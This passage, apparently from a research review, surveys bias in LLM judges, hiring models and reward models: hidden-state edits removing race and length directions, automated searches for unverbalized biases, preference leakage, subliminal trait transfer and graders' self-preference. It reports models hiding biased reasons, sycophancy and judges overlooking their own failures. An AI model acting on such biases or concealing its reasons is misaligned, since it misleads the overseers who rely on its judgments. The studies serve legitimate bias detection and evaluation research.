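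The researchers first gave the model short synthetic descriptions of people from Tamkin and colleagues' data. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states for Black people and for white people, giving two lists of numbers, $r_B$ and $r_W$. They subtracted one list from the other and divided each entry by its usual spread, so that a few very large entries would not dominate. After scaling the result to length 1, they had a direction $u$ that separates the two groups. The neutral point is halfway between the two averages along that direction:

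$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r_B \cdot u + r_W \cdot u\big).$$

Then, as the model read a résumé, they replaced the hidden state $h$ at every word and every layer with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

The product $h \cdot u$ measures how far the state lies along the race direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $b = 2$ and that one name puts the state at 5 and another at −1. The edit moves both to 2 without changing anything in the state at right angles to $u$. The researchers did the same for gender. In early trials, they instead set the race and gender components to zero, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

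In the Meta setting, editing cut the average race gap from 11.6 points to 0.6 in Mistral and from 10.3 to 0.3 in Gemma-3 12B. Across all settings, the average gaps after editing were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. These are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. In Mistral, for example, the gap after editing ranged from 3.2 points in favour of white candidates to 1.8 in favour of Black candidates. The largest gap after editing under any single instruction was 5.4 points, in favour of women.

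Editing also shrank the gaps between colleges, even though the researchers had derived the race direction from other material that mentioned none of these colleges. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college, not just responding to its prestige.

The edit had side effects, mostly in Gemma-3 12B. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 3.7 points, compared with 0.1 for Mistral. In the Meta setting, it also accepted 67% of candidates on average, up from 54%. With the legal reminder in the prompt, its acceptance rate rose from 43% to 72% for white candidates and from 56% to 73% for Black candidates. An edit that only cancelled the effect of race would more likely have brought the two rates together somewhere between 43% and 56%.

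Editing also requires access to the model's internal states, so Karvonen and Marks edited only the four open models, and employers who use closed models can't use this method.

These results support the view that bias is part of what the scorer has learned. The models represented race internally, that representation affected their decisions despite the instruction, and neutralising it removed most of the effect. The results don't show that every instruction must fail, since the researchers tested only four, none of which defined a good candidate by specific criteria.

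### Newer models and a rubric with no fairness instruction

The models in the Karvonen and Marks study date from 2024 and 2025, and some later models show less bias even without an instruction. Gao and colleagues found no significant race or gender gap in GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, whereas its predecessor GPT-4o-mini had favoured Black-sounding names. They suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old bias and then moved the models towards neutrality. But they tested only three general-purpose OpenAI models in that sequence, and their prompts were short, much like the simple prompts on which older models had appeared fair.

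Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, ran a more demanding test on two of OpenAI's newer models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models compared 572 real CVs from eleven occupations with real job descriptions, using a rubric with seven weighted criteria and a description of each score level. For example, a 3 for required skills meant that the CV showed most of the skills and lacked only one or two. The rubric deliberately contained no instruction about fairness. The researchers added one line to each CV, giving either a name or an explicit gender, ethnicity or region of origin.

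Neither model showed a statistically significant gap, and the estimated differences were at most about a third of a point out of 100. The models' scores varied from run to run, so the test could have missed a very small bias, but not a large one. Luna's score for an unchanged CV had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across runs. Over 572 CVs, that gives a standard error of roughly a quarter of a point, so a gap of one point would probably have been visible.

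With the same rubric, JEV, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, was not completely neutral. Its scores hardly varied between runs, which made small effects easier to detect, and several were statistically significant. The largest was a difference of 0.37 points out of 100 between candidates whose CVs gave their origin as Africa and those whose CVs gave it as North America.

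On the precise-standards view, this should happen when a rubric consists of narrow questions about the evidence in a CV. But Ul Haq and colleagues did not run the models without the rubric, so the models' training, rather than the rubric, may explain the result. For individual applicants, random variation was a bigger problem than bias. When the researchers rescored unchanged CVs, an average of 30% of Luna's usual top five candidates for a job, and 18% of Sol's, dropped off the shortlist.

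## Whether the features behind a bias can be put into words

Karvonen and Marks gave hiring models a written description of almost exactly the bias the models then showed, and the models' decisions still depended on race. Some people who attribute bias to what a scorer has learned go further and claim that no text can state the features behind it. Three different situations could lead someone to make that claim.

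A bias may be undiscovered, meaning that a short phrase would describe the feature behind it but nobody has thought to look for it. A developer who finds it can add a clause the same day. A bias may also be named but persistent, as race was in the hiring prompts. The scorer still responds to the feature despite the clause, so the developer needs another remedy, such as deleting the detail or editing the model. Finally, a bias may be indescribable, meaning that no short text picks out the feature. Only in this case is the writer of a rubric unable to add a prohibition that covers the bias.

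A rough test of whether a description captures the feature behind a bias is to give it to a reader and ask which of two responses the scorer will overrate. If the reader predicts well, the description is adequate, whether or not the scorer would follow a clause containing it. If readers fail with every description tried so far, but a classifier trained on the scorer's past verdicts predicts well, the bias may be indescribable, or the right description may not have occurred to anyone yet.

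### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

Auditors usually test for biases they already suspect. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for unsuspected ones. They looked for unverbalized biases in how seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student.

The search starts with a program that sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar cases and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes attributes that might affect a decision. It also writes instructions for adding each attribute to an application and for removing it. The program drops any attribute that the model under test already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary explanations.

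Next, a language model follows the instructions to write two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. Another model checks whether anything else has changed, a step that removed 42% of the proposed attributes. The model under test then decides on both versions. Let $n_+$ be the number of applications that succeed only with the attribute, and $n_-$ the number that succeed only without it. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, compares the two:

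$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_+ - n_-)^2}{n_+ + n_-}.$$

Random flips should go both ways equally often, so a large value indicates bias. Because testing many attributes would produce some large values by chance, the researchers divided the permitted error rate of 5% by the number of attributes tested.

In the last step, a language model reads the explanations for the pairs in which the decision flipped. The program discards any attribute given as a reason in more than 30% of them and classes the rest as unverbalized biases.

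One of these concerned religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for applicants from the majority religion with the same finances, a net difference of about 93 approvals over 2,500 applications. The reported p-value implies that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. Claude cited religion in its explanations for only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. In one pair with identical debt-to-income ratios, it treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other.

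Most of the other biases the search found were already known. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group. The search also found preferences that audits designed by hand had missed. QwQ-32B, an open model from the Qwen family, recommended applicants for interview 4.0 percentage points more often when the CV showed ability in Spanish, though the software job had no language requirement. Google's two Gemma 3 models approved loans more often when the application had a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. These two models and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured applicants with better English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. These newly found preferences did not appear consistently across tasks, so a developer would have to repeat the search for each use of a model.

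The search uncovered two previously unknown biases, involving formality and Spanish. A developer can now write a clause about either, although nobody has tested whether these models would follow it. The models in the study were making decisions about applicants, not grading responses, but a developer could run the same search on an automated grader, using essays in place of loan applications.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can find only biases that another model can put into words. Its successes show that some previously undiscovered biases are easy to describe, but not how many are hard to describe. The researchers tested the method by planting 20 biases in a model, each in both directions, and the search found 85% of the planted biases that the model was told to conceal. All six misses occurred because the check of the explanations mistook ordinary financial reasoning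 for a mention of the bias. This test has the same limit as the procedure, because the researchers planted each bias by writing it into the model's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request), so every bias had a description from the start.

### Removing a named bias from a reward model

A scalar reward model doesn't read instructions, so naming a bias doesn't change its scores unless the model is changed too. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried changing models with a simple edit in *One Bias After Another*. They tested five reward models, ranging from an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model, to the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

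For each bias, they compared responses with and without the feature to find a direction $u$ in the model's final hidden state, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race. They then set the state's component along $u$ to zero.

In the usual design, the last layer turns the hidden state $h$ into a score $r$ by a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, and the edited score is then

$$r' = r - (h \cdot u)(w \cdot u).$$

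The edit subtracts an amount proportional to how strongly the response shows the feature. This works well if the direction carries only the bias, but if the direction also carries something useful, the edit removes that too.

To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and a wrong answer. A fair reward model should prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often. The DeBERTa model favoured verbose answers, while several of the newer models penalised them. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to reduce length bias, and evidently overcorrected. Knowing what the bias was let them act on it but was not enough for them to correct it by the right amount.

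Removing the length direction narrowed both kinds of gap. On RewardBench 2, which the researchers had not used to find the direction, the DeBERTa model's rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, removing the direction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised the share of correct picks from 62.1% to 62.8%.

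The edit also reduced a bias against expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. After the edit, the models still preferred the direct version on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, but they preferred the hesitant version on questions where they had ranked them incorrectly. Scores had also shifted by 2 to 28% with the order of the answer options, and the edit reduced this variation in three of the five models.

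The edit can also do harm. Fein and colleagues measured how strongly reward models' preference for a high-confidence label correlated with whether they could identify the answer correctly. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, which had been using the labels sensibly. At half strength, the edit left the second model's correlation unchanged.

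### Two biases that resist the edit

Sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured agreement in 24 to 63% of cases. The edit could not reduce this error without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss.

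Yet sycophancy is easy to put into words. "Give no credit for agreeing with a user who is wrong" describes the fault exactly. The difficulty for the edit is that the fault combines two conditions. Let $a = 1$ when the response agrees with the user and $k = 1$ when the user is right. The developer wants to cancel the effect of

$$a(1-k),$$

which is 1 only for agreement with a mistaken user. Removing a direction that stands for $a$ affects both kinds of agreement. A sentence has no trouble with a combination of conditions, so failure to remove a bias along one direction is not evidence that nobody can state it. Whether a judge that could read the sentence would obey it is a separate matter, which an experiment on scalar reward models can't settle.

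The other resistant bias concerns the writing styles of particular language models. For ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the researchers measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of that model's writing. With $s_m(y)$ as the average log-probability per byte that model $m$ gives to response $y$, they used

$$\Delta s_m(y) = s_m(y) - \operatorname{median}_{j \neq m} s_j(y).$$

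Every language model gives high probability to plain, common phrasing. Subtracting the median corrects for this, so a high $\Delta s_m$ marks text that is more probable under model $m$ than under the others. Its correlation with the reward models' scores averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, in either direction. Squared, these correlations account for about 1% of the variation in score ranks on average and 4 to 16% in the strongest cases.

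Part of this may be deserved, since some of these models may write better answers than others and the calculation does not control for quality. Fein and colleagues argue that the bias could not be removed using any single direction, because style is entangled with content and depends on the prompt.

This bias can also be named, for example as "a preference for Qwen's style", but that name is less useful than "sycophancy" because it identifies where the feature comes from without describing what to look for. Somebody who reads "ignore whether this sounds like Qwen" still has to know what Qwen sounds like. On the reader test, readers given such a label might do no better than guessing.

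### Judges that favour models trained on related data

The same problem arises when developers train a smaller model, the student, on examples written by a strong model, and then use the strong model or a related one as the judge. The student picks up writing habits that the judge rates highly. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate students on each set of answers. Each of the three large models then judged the students against one another. Write $W_{ij}$ for the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The leakage score for a pair of models simplifies to

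$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - W_{ij}}{W_{ii} + W_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - W_{ji}}{W_{jj} + W_{ji}}\right).$$

If each student won 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 40% when the other teacher did, the score would be 20%. With GPT-4o and Gemini, the average scores were 23.6% for students built on Mistral-7B and 27.9% for students built on Qwen2.5-14B. With GPT-4o and Llama, they were close to zero. Those two judges may still be biased, because the score measures only their disagreement, and a preference they share would cancel out.

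Leakage was lower when the model that wrote the data was less closely related to the judge. In the Mistral experiments, it was 19 to 22% when the writer had learned from the judge's output, 8.9% when the two were different models of the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series of one family. Leakage also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% for students that copied the strong model's answers, but 5.2% for students that learned only from its choices between pairs of answers.

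The researchers asked the judges to pick out their own students' answers. The judges did no better than guessing, with accuracy of 41 to 53% on single answers and 30 to 52% on pairs. A small classifier trained on the students' writing could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The text therefore contains a feature consistent enough for a machine to learn, but the judges that favour it can't identify it. However, the classifier had learned from labelled examples and the judges had seen none, so the result shows that nobody had supplied a description of the feature, not that it can't be described.

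Another experiment comes closer to testing whether the features can be described. Li, Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the content, then measured the leakage again.

| Feature removed by rewriting | Leakage, GPT and Gemini | Leakage, Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format | 9.8% | 14.5% |
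| Wording | 11.2% | 18.2% |

For GPT and Gemini, removing style cut the leakage by about half, so a good part of the bias can be described in ordinary words such as "tone" and "punctuation". The three reductions for this pair add up to more than the original leakage, which means the categories overlap. For Llama and Gemini, they add up to only 9.1 of the 18.8 points. Unless the features interact, removing all three would leave about half of the bias, which has no description so far. Even these reductions may overstate how much of the bias the descriptions capture, because a rewrite by Qwen makes all the answers sound more like Qwen, whatever feature the instruction names.

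Describing the bias to the judge did not reduce it. On comparisons that humans had also judged, the researchers calculated how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured answers from models trained on its output than wrongly favoured the alternatives. The difference was 17.8 points with the ordinary prompt and 18.3 with one meant to counter the bias. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6, and a correction calculated from a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. An instruction is unlikely to work if the judge can't identify which answers it applies to, but the correction requires only a measurement of the bias, not an explanation of it.

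### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The strongest candidate for a bias that cannot be put into words is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that appear unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out everything except the numbers, so no reader would find any sign of cats in the lists. A student trained on the lists, starting from the same model as the teacher, sometimes becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

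Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained the student with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the size of the addition. With a medium-sized one, a student whose teacher had a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. With the largest, it mentioned them in 10.3%. Removing the standard system prompt used in training lowered the 50.4% to 12.9%. A developer can therefore disrupt the transfer without knowing what carries the trait.

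In those experiments the teacher writes the data, whereas a scorer only judges what a student has written. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judgements alone can have the same effect. A neutral student wrote five number lists per prompt. The researchers measured how much each list's probability under a judge model changed when the judge was told to love an animal. They labelled the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. They then trained one student on these labels and another on the reversed labels.

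The student with normal labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the student with reversed labels did on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas. This procedure isolates the bias, however, because subtracting the neutral judge removes every other reason for preferring a list. When the judge instead compared two lists and chose one, as an LLM judge normally does, the figures were 0%, 12% and 34%. On most questions, both students gave the target animal a higher probability than a control student trained without the judge's bias. If the labels carried the judge's preference, the student with normal labels should have done so on more questions than the one with reversed labels, but the opposite happened. Judges that already had the preference from training gave mixed results.

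*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used a more realistic training method without the subtraction. A student model of 1 to 2 billion parameters generated lists of invented syllables or numbers in groups of eight, and a judge scored each list once. Training then made the student more likely to produce the higher-scoring lists in each group. The judge was the student's own base model with a preference for one animal, and its score was the probability it assigned to the list, not a written verdict. Each run had a matching run in which the judge preferred a different animal.

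The student moved towards its judge's animal in 18 of 46 valid combinations of student, animals, type of list and way of giving the judge its preference. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. The animal that students named changed in only two combinations, and neither change was significant after correction for the number of combinations tested. When the researchers replaced the judge's scores with the average of the two judges' scores, which removes only their disagreement, the transfer disappeared in both combinations they tried.

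Kim and Choi also found simple features that explained part of what the judges were responding to. In every combination that used syllables, the judges favoured lists that shared letters with the name of their animal. With numbers, judges with some animal preferences favoured larger ones. The syllable bias can be described in words, for example as "prefers strings with the letters of 'sloth'", even though nobody would have guessed it from reading the lists.

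The letters don't fully explain the transfer, because judges from another model family favoured the same letters and the researchers detected no transfer from them. Much of the transfer seems to depend on some pattern specific to the student's own base model. Nobody has described that pattern, and the experiment doesn't show whether it can be described. Developers can still weaken the transfer by choosing a judge unrelated to the student, as they can with preference leakage.

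None of these judges used a rubric, and a rubric can keep a feature from affecting scores without describing it. If the only criterion is that a list should contain ten numbers separated by commas, and a program checks it, every valid list gets the same score, so a hidden bias toward large numbers has no effect. A vague criterion such as "the numbers look random" would let that bias affect scores again.

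## Whether narrow, checkable criteria stop graders favouring their own outputs

When a program checks a criterion, the result can't depend on who wrote the response. But more often a language model applies the criteria, even when they are just as precise. If vague standards were the only cause of bias, a judge using precise criteria should penalize its own mistakes as much as those of other models or people. Self-preference is a convenient way to test this, because researchers know who wrote each response and, where a program can establish the truth, which verdicts are wrong.

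### Twelve judges grading themselves and one another

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models complete the same tasks and then judge all the answers, including their own. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and the open gpt-oss-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and eight open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

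For two of the three benchmarks, the researchers used code to determine the correct judgements. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as using no commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems with tests that each check whether a program gives the right output for a particular input. The researchers turned each instruction and each of 5,685 tests into a yes-or-no criterion. The judges had to read each response and decide whether it met the criterion.

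The researchers then looked only at criteria that a response had failed. Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of model $G$'s failures that judge $J$ wrongly marks as passes, and let $U_J$ be the set of models from other families. The self-preference ratio is

$$R(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|U_J|}\sum_{G \in U_J} O(J,G)}.$$

A ratio of 2 means the judge overlooks its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models. A judge that overlooks 40% of every model's failures is lenient, but its ratio is 1.

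On the code benchmark, the ratio was above 1 for ten of the twelve judges, and significantly so for eight. It was 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also missed failures by gpt-oss-120B, a related model, about 12 times as often as failures by unrelated models.

On IFEval, eleven ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above 1. Many judges missed so many failures that their ratios had little room to rise. Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 96% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed every failure of its own. Eight of the twelve judges missed more than half of unrelated models' failures, which shows that even a perfectly clear criterion can be hard for a language model to apply.

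The judging format also affected self-preference. On IFEval, the researchers gave the nine open judges the same criteria in several formats. Self-preference was much stronger when the judges chose between two responses than when they gave a verdict on each criterion, so precise criteria in the prompt were not enough to prevent the stronger bias. A single score for the fraction of criteria met produced about as little self-preference as separate verdicts. Judging one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than judging them all together, so narrower questions did not always help.

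### What a ratio of 20 amounts to

GPT-5 judged 97% of the code criteria correctly, but of the two error rates in its ratio, only the one for unrelated models is tiny. The table gives both rates for seven of the judges. The last column, calculated from the published counts, estimates how many percentage points a judge's extra leniency towards itself adds to its own pass rate over all the tests.

| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio | Points added to own pass rate |
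|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 2.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | −0.6 |

GPT-5 overlooked 128 of its own 337 failures (38%), the same share as Claude Haiku. Its ratio is far higher than Claude Haiku's because it overlooked so few of the other models' failures. GPT-5 failed only 6% of the tests, so overlooking its own failures adds only about 2 points to its score. Llama 4 Maverick, with a ratio of 1.34, adds more than 7 points to its own score this way.

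The ratio therefore measures how unequally a judge treats its own failures and other models' failures, not how far it distorts a leaderboard. That inequality may matter more to a developer who uses a model to find that model's own mistakes. GPT-5 would be excellent at checking other models' code but would miss more than a third of the failures in its own.

### Favouritism or a shared misunderstanding

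A strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues found that the better models' failures were concentrated among the programs that all twelve judges found hardest to assess. When five judges from different families voted on each test, the majority still wrongly passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least two other judges must have missed each failure that the majority passed.

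However, difficulty does not explain the whole gap. Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs into bands by how accurately the twelve judges assessed them, and GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7, 14.7 and 7.4 in three of the four bands in which it had most of its failures. On the 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet had failed, GPT-5 overlooked its own failures 5.5 times as often as Sonnet's.

The easiest band contained roughly 70 of GPT-5's failures, and GPT-5 overlooked none of them. A judge that simply favoured its own work would be expected to excuse some obvious mistakes as well. (GPT-5's verdicts help to define the bands, which pushes some of its misses into the harder ones, but it is only one judge in twelve.)

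A judge may also miss its own mistakes because it repeats the error that caused them. In Python, for example, rounding 2.5 gives 2, because Python rounds ties to the nearest even number. A model that gets 3 instead will write a program that depends on that answer. When it later judges the program, it will make the same error in working out the output and mark a failed test as passed. It would do this for anyone's program with that error, but its own programs are the most likely to contain it.

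A judge might miss an error in its own program because of misunderstanding rather than favouritism. Comparing programs that fail the same test doesn't rule this out, because they can fail for different reasons. A better experiment would give the judge other models' programs containing the same error, or rewrite its own faulty program in another model's style without fixing the fault. If the judge missed the error no matter who wrote the program, the cause would be misunderstanding.

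Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, came part of the way in pairwise judging. They took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability that the judge chose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's, also worse than the rival's, and measured the probability again:

$$\Delta = P(\text{own worse answer chosen}) - P(\text{other model's worse answer chosen}).$$

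A judge that can't tell which answer is better will often choose the wrong one, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies and found that this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference. Only about half of the results remained statistically significant after correcting for it. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of being chosen, and the chance was 7.6 percentage points higher for other models' wrong answers.

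Some self-preference remained after the correction, particularly in larger models. For open-ended chat, $\Delta$ was about zero or slightly negative for the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, then rose to 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Some of this could come from a model misunderstanding a question in the same way when answering and when grading, since the substituted answers were also worse than the rival's but not necessarily wrong in the same way as the model's own.

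Other evidence is divided. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open judges whether they had written each response. On code, their combined ratio was 1.88 for the responses they recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. This suggests favouritism, although a program that looks typical of a model may also contain its typical errors. By contrast, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that judges favour their own wrong answers particularly on questions where they perform poorly, as would be expected if the same misunderstanding affected both their answers and their grading.

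That study also reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduces the bias. Pombal and colleagues found no such reduction on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low reasoning effort and 1.60 at high, with wide margins of error. Claude Sonnet's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to between 1.55 and 1.63 when the researchers set a reasoning effort. But its accuracy also rose, from 84% to 92%, which cut its total errors by about half, so it may have overlooked fewer of its own failures despite the higher ratio.

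### Medical criteria without an independent truth

No program can check most of the criteria in HealthBench, a medical benchmark written by physicians, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large judges, each from a different family, as a stand-in for the truth. Six of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1, and four significantly below. GPT-5 again had the highest ratio, 1.54, from wrong-pass rates of 8.3% and 5.4%.

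The researchers also calculated how far each judge shifted each model's total score relative to the vote, after subtracting the judge's average leniency. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. The other ten judges shifted their own scores by between −2.1 and +2.6 points. A shift of 4.6 points could change the order of leading models, but some judges shifted other models' scores by more than that. Qwen 3 4B overrated Llama 4 Maverick by 7.1 points, for example, and Gemma 3 12B underrated GPT-5 by 8.1.

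GPT-5's bonus could also come from accurate grading. If GPT-5 gave correct advice that most of the five judges failed to recognise, its accurate verdict would count as self-preference. The choice of judges can also hide bias, because each judge's own family had a vote. When the researchers left out those votes, the ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 for GPT-5 and from 1.00 to 1.26 for gpt-oss-120B.

Pombal and colleagues found no detectable difference in self-preference among criteria about communication quality, accuracy and following instructions. If vagueness caused self-preference, it should be stronger on the communication criteria, which are the vaguer kind. The subject of the conversation had more effect, and self-preference was stronger in conversations about emergency referrals and global health. Criteria that deduct points for a fault produced slightly more self-preference than those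 that award points.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader rubric on eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each then scored all eight anonymous answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness, and ranked them. Every judge placed its own answer higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

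When the judges ranked the answers to a sample of 100 questions without the criteria, the average advantage for their own answers was 1.26 positions, so the rubric made almost no difference. However, its criteria were broad, and the judges did not have to follow their scores when ranking, so the result is only weak evidence about narrow criteria. The study also has no independent measure of quality, because the physicians' review was unfinished. A judge might rank its own answer higher because it applied the same medical judgement when answering and when ranking, and that judgement could be right.

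The study's results on self-preference depend heavily on the measure used. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower. Raw scores reflect how severely a judge marks in general, so a severe judge can give its own answer a low score and still rank it first.

### Why the exam study found no family preference

Lin found that judges from the GPT and Claude families did not favour their own family's exam answers. This is probably mainly because the judges had the official answers. If a judge has a false belief about geography, comparing its own answer with the official one will reveal the error. A test that states a program's correct output doesn't reveal a judge's misunderstanding of how the program runs in the same way, because the judge still has to work out what the program would produce.

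The two studies also measured different things. Pombal and colleagues counted only failures, whereas Lin averaged scores over all the answers, which earned about 87% of full marks. Averaging shrinks the effect of overlooked failures. GPT-5's results on code, for example, show a ratio of 20 but a gain of only about 2 points. Lin's study had only 24 questions, so it could easily have missed a real preference of that size.

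Differences in quality between the two families' answers do not explain Lin's result, but such differences can distort measurements of family preference. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families compared pairs of responses. The usual measure of bias compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. On this measure, Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi unbiased, but the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's responses.

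Awuni and colleagues instead compared how much related and unrelated judges favoured the same family's responses. On this measure, judges from all four families favoured their own family's responses, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6. In a statistical model that controlled for quality and length, adding the probability of each response under the judge's own language model reduced the family effect by 61%. Judges may therefore favour familiar text, though this result doesn't establish cause.

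The same comparison applied to Lin's averages still shows no preference for answers from the judges' own model family. GPT judges scored GPT answers higher than Claude judges did, by 0.013 of full marks, but they scored Claude answers higher by even more, 0.022.

No one independently checked Lin's graded answers, so an error that both families of judges made would have gone unnoticed. Pombal and colleagues could detect such errors on code because they ran the programs.

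### Panels of judges and the errors they share

A common remedy for self-preference is to replace the single judge with a panel of models from different developers, so that no model's grade depends on its own judgment alone. On code, the five-judge panel in Pombal and colleagues' study cut the ratio from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's outputs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet's. The reduction was significant for four of the five panel members. On IFEval, none of the individual reductions was significant.

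A majority vote works best when judges make different mistakes. If five judges each err on 20% of items independently, the majority is wrong on about 6%. If they all err on the same items, the majority is still wrong on 20%.

Pombal and colleagues measured how much the judges' errors overlap, using criteria that all twelve models had failed, so that any pass a judge gave was an error. Agreement between the judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on code. The judges shared some errors but made many others separately, which is consistent with the idea that using a panel of judges partly reduces self-preference.

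A panel's verdicts also depend on which model families its judges come from. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel. When judges had official answers, by contrast, panels added almost nothing. Lin's reliability was 0.923 with two judges and 0.922 with six.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether judges of a different kind make different errors. They compared JEV, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, with three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The comparison used about 5,000 combinations of a response and a criterion, all with human labels, and all the judges read the same criteria.

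The researchers took JEV's 12 most confident errors on multi-level criteria from each of seven datasets. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as JEV in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More capable models from the same three developers also repeated most of these errors, and combining judges by vote did not significantly improve on the most accurate single judge.

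Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, report a similar overlap in pairwise judging, where the same misleading prompts tended to sway both kinds of model. They did not test self-preference.

Some of these shared "errors" may not be mistakes by the judges. In the datasets with several human raters, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about. Self-preference also doesn't explain the overlap, since a mistake that every judge makes about a response can't come from one judge favouring its own output. But the overlap limits how much a panel can help when one model's failures are hard for all the judges to detect.

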